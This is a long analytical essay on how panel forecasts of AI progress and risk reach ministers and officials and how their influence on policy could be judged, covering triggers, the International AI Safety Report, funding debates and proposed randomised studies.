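In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions did not help settle their disagreement about long-term risk. The institute compared their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates than the least accurate.

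Forecasters can predict next year's benchmark scores by extending a line on a graph, but to predict deaths from AI by 2040, they have to judge what governments will ban, what companies will release, and whether safeguards will work. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) writes that the technical forecasts in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an early set of predictions by Daniel Kokotajlo, mostly held up, while those about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly didn't. Nardo argues that these forces will increasingly determine how AI turns out, so a reputation built on forecasting capabilities may soon be worth less.

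Adoption adds its own delays. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster discussing robotaxis compared capability to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because companies have to expand city by city and deal with each set of regulations. He may be wrong about the speed of adoption, but benchmark results from 2026 can't show whether he is.

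The next large group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030, and officials will learn more from some than from others about which forecasters to trust. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, an official who started with equal confidence in both groups should be 90% confident in the experts on that subject, because they gave the outcome nine times the probability that superforecasters did. If he doesn't, her confidence in the superforecasters should rise only from 50% to 52%, because both groups thought that outcome likely, at 99% for superforecasters and 91% for experts.

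## Getting a forecast in front of the people who decide

A forecast usually passes through several people before it reaches a minister. In Britain, officials who notice a problem write to senior leaders, who tell them to ignore it, watch it or come back with options. The officials then draft advice with a recommendation, senior staff clear it, and the minister chooses. A panel's forecast could help at any of these points, but somebody first has to copy it from the platform into the paperwork.

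### Where forecasts get lost

Often nobody asked for the forecast. James Newport, the former Treasury official who now runs the Swift Centre, says senior officials frequently don't know which risks to look at, so a precise answer to somebody else's question is of little use to them. People who build AI forecasting tools have told him their users want help finding the right questions more than they want probabilities. At a conference in June 2026, Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute similarly advised researchers to start with the questions policymakers care about instead of the academic literature (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

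Some of the American officials whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed suggested taking forecasting questions from the National Security Strategy or from the National Security Council's own requests. Each forecast would then have a likely reader from the start.

Even if an official puts a probability into a draft, someone may take it out. Advice to a British secretary of state goes through senior officials and the private office, the small team that manages a minister's papers. Newport expects one of them to send back a raw percentage as too technical. American analysts must document the basis for their judgments, and one interviewee thought the classified market's forecasts were hard to cite in the required way. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says much the same about public platforms in a reply to the essay *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*.

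A forecast can also reach the minister and make no difference. Newport worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly, and he doubts that many would know what to do with a percentage. One of the American interviewees found the market's forecasts "interesting, but not immediately relevant", and they ended up among the many things policymakers mean to read but rarely do.

### What two suppliers have learned

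Newport thinks officials gain more from seeing where they disagree than from a small improvement in accuracy. Suppose one official puts the chance of an AI-assisted attack on the national payments system at 10% and another at 50%. In an ordinary meeting, both might say that an attack "could happen" and believe they agreed. Once they give numbers, the chair can ask why they differ, and may find that one counted only attacks that stop payments for a day while the other counted any break-in.

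Newport entered an essay prize run by someone who helped make the prediction market Manifold. That organiser partly agrees, and admits in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* to having seen a tension between entertaining traders and giving useful information to whoever asked the question.

Barack Obama faced a disagreement of this kind before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. According to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), the CIA's deputy director was 60% confident in the intelligence, while other analysts settled on 40%. Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation". Knowing about the gap could help him ask what the two sides saw differently, or work out whether the raid was worth the risk at 60% but not at 40%.

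Newport goes further and counts a project as a success if officials reason more carefully, even if the project doesn't change their final advice. That may be right, but the standard is convenient for a supplier because outsiders can't check whether it has been met.

Adam Siegel, the founder of Cultivate Labs, says his company lost clients because of low participation and unused forecasts, which he blames on culture and politics. The two problems reinforce each other, since employees have little reason to keep forecasting for managers who don't listen. Siegel has seen organisations ignore accurate forecasts of product demand, launch dates and overspending because acting on them would have forced someone to admit a mistake or give up some control.

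His claim that none of more than 150 clients left over accuracy is weaker evidence than it sounds, because managers who weren't using the forecasts had little reason to check them against what happened.

Both men's businesses would also benefit if governments and donors decided that what they lacked was help with using forecasts. The Swift Centre earns most of its money from projects with organisations that want to use forecasts in decisions, and Newport mentioned in the same online debate that it was advising a British minister's team. Cultivate Labs helped run INFER and the RAND platform, and has spent the past couple of years moving towards the kind of service that Siegel now recommends. Still, saying that customers ignore forecasts reflects badly on both businesses.

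A third account comes from a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises donors. The researcher investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank, and found that almost everyone they spoke to saw good forecasts as a side effect of work they valued more, such as writing useful questions and bringing important disagreements into the open.

### How officials read words and numbers

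An official who removes a percentage usually replaces it with a word, and readers interpret such words differently. When Ciocca and colleagues asked American officials and analysts what probability they would assign to "moderately likely", most answers fell between 50% and 75%, with an average of about 56%.

Since 2015 the US intelligence community has tied words like "likely" to probability ranges, in this case 55% to 80%. Barbara Mellers of the Good Judgment Project has questioned in a National Academies publication whether a seven-point scale makes enough distinctions. Agencies that keep using words could still choose ones that readers understand better. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) describes scales built from evidence of how people understand each term. Readers understood those scales better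 than the official ones used by the US National Intelligence Council, Britain's Defence Intelligence and the UN's climate panel.

Even a good scale of words is imprecise for rare events. Most people would call both a 3% risk and an 8% risk "very unlikely", although the second is nearly three times as high.

Most of the people Ciocca and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages, which seems to contradict Newport. But many of the American interviewees were analysts or had worked with forecasting platforms, while Newport was describing politicians and the staff who protect their time. One American suggested rounding to the nearest 5% to avoid implying too much precision. Rounding 63% to 65% does no harm, but rounding 3% to 5% or 8% to 10% could matter if a decision depends on whether the risk is above 5%.

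In survey experiments reported in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) found that national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. These results contradict the common objection that giving leaders numbers will make them reckless through false precision. The experiments recorded survey answers rather than real decisions, but they are some of the best evidence that a number can change what an official wants to do.

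Friedman and colleagues also found that when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate among them. So a ministry has a better case for giving its leaders a panel's numbers than for asking untrained leaders to produce their own.

Friedman's *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgments by 1,894 national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners, and found that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident. They were especially prone to false positives, being too ready to believe that something was true or would happen. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) adds that the pattern held for civilians and soldiers, men and women, and Americans and non-Americans. A minister may therefore arrive at a meeting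 too sure of the answer. Staff could ask her to write down her own estimate before they show her the panel's, so that she notices any gap.

Training seems to help. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* found that two minutes of it significantly improved the officials' judgments. Of the proposed ways to get more out of forecasts, training has the strongest experimental support. But the experiment measured how well officials made their own estimates, and officials who get better at that may still ignore a panel's forecasts.

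The British study *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) recommends training decision-makers' staff as well as the decision-makers themselves. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for ministers, commissioned the study, which looked at how to present intelligence that AI has helped to produce. The recommendation would also suit panel forecasts, because a private secretary who understands a probability is less likely to cut it from the minister's papers.

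### Putting the forecast inside a story

Siegel's main remedy is to use the forecast as part of a broader explanation, not as the finished product. He says senior people think about a few plausible futures, a few factors that could decide between them, and the decisions they will have to make. They will engage with a 63% probability on a narrow question if it helps to explain which future is becoming more likely, but not if it is presented on its own.

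RAND and Metaculus's maps of linked questions work this way. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* includes a map on how AI will change now that companies have released AI agents as desktop products.

This approach needs good written reasons for the forecasts. The American intelligence market didn't summarise forecasters' reasons systematically, and one interviewee thought this was why readers struggled to interpret its probabilities. Organisers can pay forecasters for their reasons, as RAND did in a contest with Metaculus. It asked 21 policy questions and gave prizes for accuracy and for comments that identified what could drive the outcome and how that should affect the forecast.

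The evidence for narrative briefs consists mostly of what readers and suppliers say they prefer. A vivid account of an AI disaster can also make a 5% chance feel like 50%. An interviewee in the study by Ciocca and colleagues asked to see what makes the event less likely as well as what makes it more likely, which would reduce this distortion.

Officials also wanted to know how many people had forecast, who they were, how the platform worked and how accurate it had been. That is too much for a short brief, so Hughes and colleagues suggest layering the information, with a conclusion that anyone can understand and technical details for readers who ask. They also recommend short, optional expert briefings just before important meetings. Their research included interviews, focus groups and an exercise in which senior officials responded to a simulated scenario.

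Researchers found that decision-makers trusted intelligence from AI more when sources that didn't use AI supported it. That is another reason to send the most important questions to a human panel, even if the AI is just as accurate.

### A competition to write the advice

In February 2026 the Swift Centre launched a competition to turn AI forecasts into advice that a minister could use. Newport, who ran it, thinks most writing on AI policy reviews technical risks and avoids the hard parts of putting a policy into practice. He had in mind an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation.

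The centre's forecasters made predictions on five topics, mostly looking 18 to 24 months ahead: what AI agents will be able to do alone, jobs in British finance and IT, a possible crash in AI investment, autonomous weapons, and biological threats. Entrants received the forecasts with detailed reasons, chose one, and wrote to a named political leader using a four-page template modelled on real government advice. The template covered the background, up to three options with their costs and risks, and a recommendation. Entrants could disagree with the forecast if they explained why.

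The competition produced 29 pieces of advice, which the centre published on an open dashboard. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* highlighted some of them, including a plan to limit India's exposure to a crash in the AI chip market, a British doctrine on autonomous weapons, and proposals to prevent deaths from an outbreak linked to a language model. The judges had worked in fields such as energy, national security and AI policy in the UK and the US. The centre said it would help the best entrants get their entries to decision-makers, but it doesn't seem to have reported that any government has adopted one.

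The format is useful because a busy official can do more with four pages of options than with a dashboard of probabilities. But the competition couldn't show whether the forecasts improved the advice, because every entrant received them. The organizers could test this in a second round by giving half the entrants the probabilities and the other half only the background research, then having judges score the entries without knowing who had received the probabilities. They could also ask each author how much the forecast would have to change to alter their recommendation, since an author who can't answer probably didn't use the forecast.

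Ministries should also be careful about taking forecasts and recommendations from the same supplier, because it could choose questions that make its preferred policy look urgent.

### Working through analysts' existing methods

Intelligence analysts already have set methods and standards, and a separate forecasting platform adds to their work. The May 2026 proposal by Stebbins and colleagues would avoid this by making forecasting part of those methods, including red team analysis, in which staff challenge a plan or take an opponent's side. They argue that well-structured questions and numerical probabilities support the principles that intelligence directives set for analysts.

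For example, an analyst who had written three scenarios for China's chip industry could find the event that would best distinguish between them and ask a panel how likely it was. The analyst would include the answer in a report that policymakers already read. This avoids much of the trouble over who owns the platform, though somebody still has to pay for the panel. No published trial seems to show whether analysts who work this way make better judgments or influence decisions more.

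Agencies could also require analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Sixty percent of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed supported this, while opponents feared that analysts would treat it as a formality. Ciocca and colleagues seem to have drawn on some of the same interviews, since the two reports share at least one quotation. They put more weight on the worry about rigid rules, but found that nearly everyone wanted analysts to explain their disagreements. An agency could satisfy most of these people by requiring an explanation only when an analyst's estimate differs from the forecast by at least 20 percentage points.

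Many interviewees thought analysts would be more likely to include the crowd's forecast in each report if a senior official asked for it than if a rule required it. One interviewee suggested putting some forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, because other offices would then use the platform, hoping for the same attention. Another believed that a few stories of accurate forecasts changing important decisions would persuade more analysts than any rigorous study of accuracy. They may be right about what persuades people, but a senior supporter can lose an election or change jobs, and their successor may not ask for the forecasts.

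### Agreeing in advance what would change the decision

Siegel also wants leaders to agree beforehand how a forecast will affect a decision. Nine years earlier, the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) made a related argument, urging agencies to work out how much each outcome matters to them and to organise themselves so they can act when predictions change.

Suppose an AI-assisted attack on the payments system would cost the country £400 million, and a £20 million backup system would prevent the whole loss. The backup is worth buying if the chance of an attack is above 5%, because 5% of £400 million is £20 million.

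| Panel's forecast | Average loss averted | Average gain after paying £20 million | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | £12 million | −£8 million | No |
| 8% | £32 million | £12 million | Yes |
| 40% | £160 million | £140 million | Yes |
| 60% | £240 million | £220 million | Yes |

A rise in the risk from 3% to 8% changes whether the ministry should buy the backup system. A rise from 40% to 60% is four times as large in percentage points, but the ministry should buy the system at either figure. This decision fits the American official's remark that big decisions rarely depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%. If the backup cost £120 million, however, the threshold would be 30%, and the ministry should buy it at a risk of 40% but not at 20%.

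The threshold also depends on how well the measure works. If the backup had only a 50% chance of averting the loss, the ministry should buy it only when the risk was above 10% (£20 million ÷ (0.5 × £400 million)), so a risk of 8% would no longer be enough. Officials can often learn more by checking a measure's cost and effectiveness than by asking a panel for a more precise forecast.

A ministry could turn this calculation into a trigger, a written agreement about what will happen if the forecast passes a certain level:

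> **Trigger.** Each month the panel will forecast the chance that, before 1 January 2029, an AI-assisted attack stops national payments for at least a day. Forecasters must assume that the ministry won't buy the backup system, whatever happens. If the median forecast is above 5% for two months in a row, or above 10% in any month, the head of resilience will put the purchase to the minister within ten working days. The ministry will reserve £20 million for the purchase until the end of 2028.

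Without the second sentence, forecasters who expected the ministry to buy the backup as soon as the risk looked serious could reasonably forecast a low chance of losing payments for a day. The ministry would then see the low number and leave the system unprotected.

Waiting for a second month stops one odd set of answers from forcing a decision, and the 10% rule lets the ministry move faster if AI suddenly improves. Using the median gives some protection against forecasters who want a particular result, but scoring them adds almost none, because someone who believes the risk is 4% but reports 6% worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0004 (0.02²).

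Once the trigger is met, the minister must make a decision but is free to choose what to do. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, asked for this arrangement at the Harvard conference. She wanted predictions to guide her up to the point of decision and a human to be responsible for what happened next.

A trigger could also get a forecast through clearance. The private office might cut "the panel's median forecast is 8%", but it would find it harder to cut "the risk has passed the level at which you agreed to consider a £20 million backup", which the minister can understand without knowing anything about forecasting.

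The case for triggers rests on this kind of reasoning because there is little evidence from governments that have tried them. Siegel complains that hardly anyone funds studies of the rare organisations that have made forecasts part of their decisions. Ministers have a reason to avoid triggers. If a minister refuses to buy the backup after the forecast passes 5%, and an attack follows, a document will show that she had agreed to treat 5% as serious.

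## Judging whether forecasts reached decision-makers and changed policy

If a government writes down in advance which forecast would trigger a decision, outsiders can compare the forecast with what the minister did next. Few decisions about AI leave such a record. Forecast suppliers tend to say that their work "informed" policy, which could mean that a minister changed her mind or only that an analyst downloaded the forecast.

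### A test with five rungs

It helps to break the path from forecast to decision into five rungs, each with its own standard of evidence.

| Rung | What happened | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Anyone can read the forecast | A dated copy |
| Cited | An official document refers to it | The passage and its reference |
| Briefed | Officials heard or read about it | Slides, an agenda or an official's confirmation, with the team named |
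| Weighed | Officials used it to compare options | Advice, minutes or an impact assessment in which it bears on the choice |
| Changed the decision | Officials chose differently because of it | A record of what they would otherwise have done, or similar decisions made without it |

A forecast can reach decision-makers without being published. For example, a supplier might brief a minister on it privately. A briefing counts as reaching decision-makers only if someone in the room had power over the decision, so a talk to a department's analysts may not qualify.

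People most easily confuse weighing a forecast with being influenced by it. Suppose officials advise the minister to buy the £20 million backup for the payments system, quoting the panel's estimate of an 8% risk. If their own estimate was already 7%, above the 5% threshold, they would have given the same advice without the panel, though its forecast may have made them more confident.

It is also possible to underestimate the influence of forecasts, because public documents will miss some of it, especially when governments decided not to do something. For example, an official might read that a risk is 3% and quietly drop a proposal before anyone writes about it.

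### The International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the best example of official use of panel forecasts. Governments asked for this series of reports after the 2023 AI Safety Summit. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who commented on a draft. In the foreword, the chair, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes that the team used new research from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to give policymakers more specific scenarios and forecasts.

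The section on AI capabilities in 2030 cites LEAP, the institute's expert panel, at least three times. The citations include the panel's forecast that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030 and its forecast for FrontierMath, where experts saw even odds that AI would score 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030.

The expert forecast for FrontierMath turned out to be far too low. AI had reached 94% by September 2026, seven months after the Safety Report came out. Advisers from dozens of countries had a chance to read the forecast, so in this case its wide reach may have done more harm than good.

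The third citation omits the panel's figure. In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues write that experts expect the use of driverless vehicles to "still be limited in 2030". The panel's median forecast was that driverless cars' share of US ride-hailing trips would grow about 74-fold by then, to 20%. Both statements can be true, because ride-hailing is a small part of all driving, but a transport official who read only the Safety Report would not learn that the panel expected such rapid growth.

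The same section describes a pilot study in which METR asked how likely AI was to soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% if AI could outperform human researchers on projects lasting a month. This is probably the most useful forecast in the section for a ministry, because it identifies a warning sign and shows how much that sign would change the forecasters' estimate.

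Other sections omit relevant panel forecasts. In the section on biological and chemical weapons, Bengio and colleagues say the main gap in the evidence is the step from measured capabilities to estimates of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute had published a panel's attempt at that step in July 2025, but the section gives no probability of an AI-enabled epidemic. The section on jobs describes economists' disagreements in words but doesn't mention LEAP's forecast, published three months earlier, of how many work hours AI would assist with in 2030.

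A citation in this series doesn't by itself show that a forecast influenced policy, because the series contains no policy recommendations. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords, which suggests that their offices at least knew the document's purpose, but the forewords don't show whether either minister read the forecasts.

### Two sets of government scenarios

The Safety Report also summarises the OECD's 2026 paper on how AI might develop by 2030. The OECD describes four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and considers all of them plausible. The summary relies on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, Epoch AI's data on computing power, the OECD's own measures of AI capability and historical comparisons. For example, it compares a stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled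 off. It gives no probabilities for the scenarios and cites no panel forecasts.

Britain's scenarios don't use panel forecasts either. The 2026 set from the Government Office for Science doesn't mention Metaculus, Good Judgment or the Forecasting Research Institute in its text or reference list. The list has 11 entries under Epoch AI, 11 under the AI company Anthropic and five under its competitor OpenAI.

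It also includes a news story whose headline reports a prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company will have "a legitimate AI researcher by 2028". The team reasonably cites it as evidence of what AI developers are trying to do. But the evidence base therefore includes a forecast from someone with a product to sell and none from scored panels.

The scenarios cite the Safety Report, but only for what AI systems can do now. LEAP's forecasts therefore reached one official document, the Safety Report, but not the scenarios that drew on it. Someone who counts citations without checking what each one is for could record this as a second success for the panel.

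The scenarios include no panel forecasts, partly because of the decision to leave likelihoods out. But under the accompanying guidance, officials should ask how they would know which future they were moving towards and what they would need to measure. A panel could help answer both questions. The omission also matters more than it would in an ordinary research paper, because the government's chief scientific adviser wants departments to use these scenarios as a "shared baseline".

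RAND's researchers have made more use of panels. Sarma and colleagues cite the LEAP paper and three publications from the Safety Report series. RAND isn't part of the US government, so these citations show that policy researchers read the forecasts, but not that officials did.

### Central banks and legislatures

The Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI's economic effects is most relevant to central banks and budget offices. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published the study without endorsing it, and the publication contains no evidence that anyone who sets interest rates has used its forecasts. The study's forecast that AI would raise growth to 3.5% assumes rapid AI progress and is not a Federal Reserve forecast.

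The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic and budget projections for the US Congress, would be a good place to look for influence because it publishes its projections and explains its revisions. If it raised its growth forecast towards the 2.5% that the study's economists expected and cited the study as a reason, outsiders could see that it had weighed the panel's view. They could also ask how much of the revision came from the study and how much from new productivity data.

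There is less evidence about legislatures. Two members of Congress took part in the January 2026 meeting on warning signs of more autonomous AI, but participants discussed what to watch for, not a panel's probabilities. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often American or British legislators cite panel forecasts in hearings, reports and bills on AI.

Such a count would take little work, but the search terms matter. "Metaculus", "superforecaster" and "Forecasting Research Institute" should produce few false hits. Searches for "good judgment" will return everyday uses of the phrase, "LEAP" will return leap years, and "prediction market" will return arguments about gambling. The count should also separate witnesses who quote a forecast from committees that repeat it in their conclusions, because a witness can put a forecast into the official record without any legislator noticing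 it.

### Abramovitch against forecasting

In 2026 Marcus Abramovitch argued that donors should stop funding forecasting. He ranked first on the Manifold prediction market for about a year and has made tens of thousands of dollars on real-money markets. He points out that he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

Abramovitch estimates that donors in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, have put nearly $100 million into forecasting. The money has gone to the Forecasting Research Institute, Metaculus, the Swift Centre and others. He doesn't itemise the total, but it is plausible given that charitable funders gave $11.4 million to INFER and its successor.

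He thinks supporters started with a tool and then looked for problems it might solve. If forecasts were valuable, he argues, more of the money would pay for teams to answer important questions, and less would go to platforms and software. He accepts that donors can reasonably fund projects that are unlikely to succeed, but only if they stop funding the ones that fail. He knows of very few results from forecasting that compare with those of other causes, such as lives saved by malaria nets or hens no longer kept in cages. He suspects that forecasting still gets support because it is fun and has become part of the movement's culture.

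Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that the institute has informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, advised senior US national security decision-makers, and informed research at American and British agencies. It has also presented to, or is in contact with, the Congressional Budget Office, Britain's technology department and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. He could not publish most of the details.

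Rosenberg also objected to the comparison with malaria nets. He thinks donors should instead compare his institute with think tanks and organisations such as Epoch AI, whose research helps many people a little and is hard to link to any one result. Governments and donors are spending billions of dollars on AI policy, so he thinks it is reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on finding out whose predictions to trust.

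Abramovitch distrusts arguments that multiply a small percentage by a large sum, because people are bad at estimating small percentages. For example, if forecasts made $10 billion of spending on AI 1% more effective, they would be worth $100 million. Nobody has measured the actual improvement, and if it is 0.01%, the benefit is $1 million.

A researcher in the debate suggested replacing the guess with a measurement. An organisation could record which of its teams use forecasts, how much those teams spend, and how far the forecasts shift that spending. For example, if a department spends £1 billion, and forecasts appear in the advice on 5% of it and redirect a tenth of that 5%, they have moved £5 million. Someone would still have to work out whether the £5 million was better spent as a result.

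Rosenberg wrote that forecasting research has had far less impact than he had hoped, and that he is uncertain whether it will have enough in future. He also agreed with a critic that it isn't enough to state that forecasts informed a policy.

### What confidential claims can support

Without documents, some of Rosenberg's claims are more credible than others. It is reasonable to accept that the institute has given presentations to officials, because he named three government bodies, any of which could contradict him, and agencies often invite researchers to give talks. He didn't say how senior the officials were or what they had to decide.

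His claim to have affected important decisions is harder to accept on his word, even if he is sincere, because he can't know what the officials would have done without him. They may have thanked him for a forecast that supported what they already planned to do.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that the institute has changed at least one important government decision. If it has, its chief executive would make a claim like this perhaps 95% of the time. If it hasn't, he might still believe it has and say so 60% of the time. Hearing his claim should then raise the outsider's estimate from 30% to about 40%.

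A statement from a named official describing a decision that changed would be much better evidence. If such a statement has a 50% chance of appearing when the influence is real and a 5% chance when it isn't, it should raise the same outsider's estimate from 30% to 81%. These probabilities are illustrative, but the gap between 40% and 81% would remain large under most reasonable assumptions.

Secrecy also weakens the case against the institute, because national security officials would probably keep useful forecasts private. Outsiders should therefore expect to find few public examples even if forecasts often matter. Abramovitch is right that the public record contains little proof, but this doesn't show that the $100 million achieved nothing.

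The institute has shown its funders details of its confidential work and let them judge its value. This is better than keeping the details from everyone, but funders have an incentive to believe they chose well. An independent reviewer with the right clearances could examine every government project, including the failures, and publish only the totals, without naming an agency or revealing a forecast. For example, the reviewer might report that officials read the forecast in 15 of 20 projects, used it to compare options in eight, and changed course in two.

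The institute also sets targets for how often prominent publications cite its work. Citations are easy to count, but a research group that aims for them may choose questions that interest journalists and other researchers over those a ministry has to decide. The Safety Report's treatment of driverless cars also shows that a publication can cite research without reporting its forecast.

Showing that forecasts influenced decisions would not settle the argument, because a forecast can make a decision worse. One critic of Rosenberg's reply thought that superforecasters badly underestimate the risk of human extinction from AI. If so, their advice might have led AI companies to adopt weaker safeguards. Rosenberg answered that the work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cybersecurity risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. Both groups could be wrong, but the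 companies would have heard much the same from the specialists.

### The public case: a call for better AI tests

Rosenberg described one case in enough detail for outsiders to assess. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited researchers to apply for funding to build better tests of AI systems. He says the institute's 2022 tournament partly inspired the call for applications, and the funder's public announcement cites the tournament.

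The participants had predicted that AI would reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years. Those who disagreed about the danger of AI mostly agreed about progress on these tests, so better results would do little to settle their argument. A funder who wanted evidence that could change minds therefore had a reason to pay for new tests.

This is good evidence that the funder weighed the forecasts. The evidence that the forecasts changed its decision is weaker, because it comes only from what the funder told Rosenberg. Anyone who followed AI could see that exams were becoming too easy for models, so the funder might have made the same decision without the tournament. Open Philanthropy also pays for much of the institute's work, which made it unusually receptive to the forecasts.

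The case doesn't involve a government either. A foundation that already believes in forecasting can act on a result without clearing it through a private office or defending it to a legislature. But the case suggests that a panel may be most useful when it shows what people disagree about, as several suppliers have also found. Learning that the existing tests were the wrong ones to argue over seems to have mattered more to the funder than any single probability.

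### What decision-makers cited instead

AI companies have published their reasons for some important safety decisions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than it had used for any earlier model. According to Bengio and colleagues, tests had not clearly shown that the model could give dangerous help with weapons, but the company could not rule out that further tests would. OpenAI gave a similar reason when it applied stricter safeguards to two of its systems later that year. Google DeepMind took extra precautions after one of its models set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

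All three companies wrote down thresholds before testing their models against them. In the Safety Report's summary, none of the companies' published reasons includes a panel's estimate of how likely an attack was. The Forecasting Research Institute published its study of biological risk in July 2025, two months after Anthropic's decision, so the published version can't have affected it.

Rosenberg's claim could still be true. He says the institute informed the companies' general policies, and forecasters could have helped set a threshold long before a particular model reached it. To check this, outsiders would need to see policy drafts from before and after the forecasters' advice. The institute has also done private research on AI and cybersecurity and plans to publish some of it. If it names the companies or agencies involved, readers can at least compare the date of each forecast with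 the date of any change in policy.

"We could not rule it out" is a reasonable basis for taking precautions, but it gives other readers little information about the size of the risk, because it is true whether the chance that the model is dangerous is 2% or 60%. In Britain's 2026 scenarios, the Government Office for Science cites Anthropic's announcement as evidence that AI systems crossed critical thresholds in 2025, and says they had been found to "substantially increase the risk of severe misuse". Anthropic had said only that it could not rule this out.

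Stating a probability might have prevented the mistake. If Anthropic had written that its experts saw a 25% chance that the model had crossed the threshold, an official would have found it harder to report that it had. The companies might have made the same decisions, since 25% is plenty of reason for caution, but the governments that later relied on them would have benefited.

The Government Office for Science also explains some of its own choices. For example, it raised the adoption score in its mass job loss scenario from 3 to 5 because, it reasoned, AI couldn't displace so many workers unless a great many firms were using it. This is sensible, and it didn't need a forecast, because people can judge whether a scenario makes sense by thinking it through. A panel would help more with estimating how likely such widespread adoption is by 2030.

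### A study that could settle influence

Officials can't reliably report whether a forecast changed their minds. An official who thought a risk was 10% before reading a forecast of 40% may sincerely remember having been worried all along. Researchers therefore need to record the official's intended decision before the official sees the forecast.

A ministry could add three questions to the form that accompanies its policy advice, asking officials which option they favour, how much they would spend on it, and how likely they think the main risk is. Officials would answer before reading the panel's forecast and again afterwards.

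This would not be enough by itself, because people sometimes change their minds just from being asked twice. The ministry would need to choose at random which decisions come with a forecast. For the rest, officials would read a briefing of the same length with the same background facts but no probabilities. The difference between the two groups would show what the forecasts added.

The study would need to cover many decisions. Suppose officials change their preferred option 10% of the time after the ordinary briefing and 20% of the time after the forecast. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 196 decisions in each group (7.84 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ 0.1²). No minister makes nearly 400 major decisions about AI, but several departments together might make that many smaller ones, such as which research to fund or which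 companies to inspect first.

Many good forecasts will not change a decision, because they fall on the same side of the decision's threshold as the official's own estimate. If forecasts fall on the other side in a quarter of cases, and the official follows them in half of those, they will change one decision in eight, even though she takes them seriously. The form should therefore also record the threshold, so that researchers can look separately at the cases where the forecast pointed to a different decision.

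The forecasts would also need to be good. The researchers could score them once the questions resolved, and ask independent reviewers to judge the decisions without knowing which officials had seen a probability. Otherwise the ministry might learn that forecasts persuade officials without learning whether that influence is desirable.

There is little sign that anyone has done this inside a government. The earlier experiments with national security professionals randomly assigned numerical probabilities, but they measured survey answers, not policy decisions. The researcher who suggested tracking spending works on a platform that collects forecasts of social science results. That researcher knew of no randomised trials of how forecasts affect organisations, but was working on one.

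For rare decisions, such as whether to block the release of a powerful model, a ministry could keep sealed records instead. Before reading the forecast, the responsible official would write down her recommendation and what would change it, and someone outside her team would store the timestamped note. She would then read the forecast and make her final recommendation. Two years later, an auditor could open the notes and publish how many recommendations had changed, without revealing the secret ones. Ten notes would be too few for firm statistics, but they would show what officials had expected to change their minds and whether their recommendations changed after they read the forecast.
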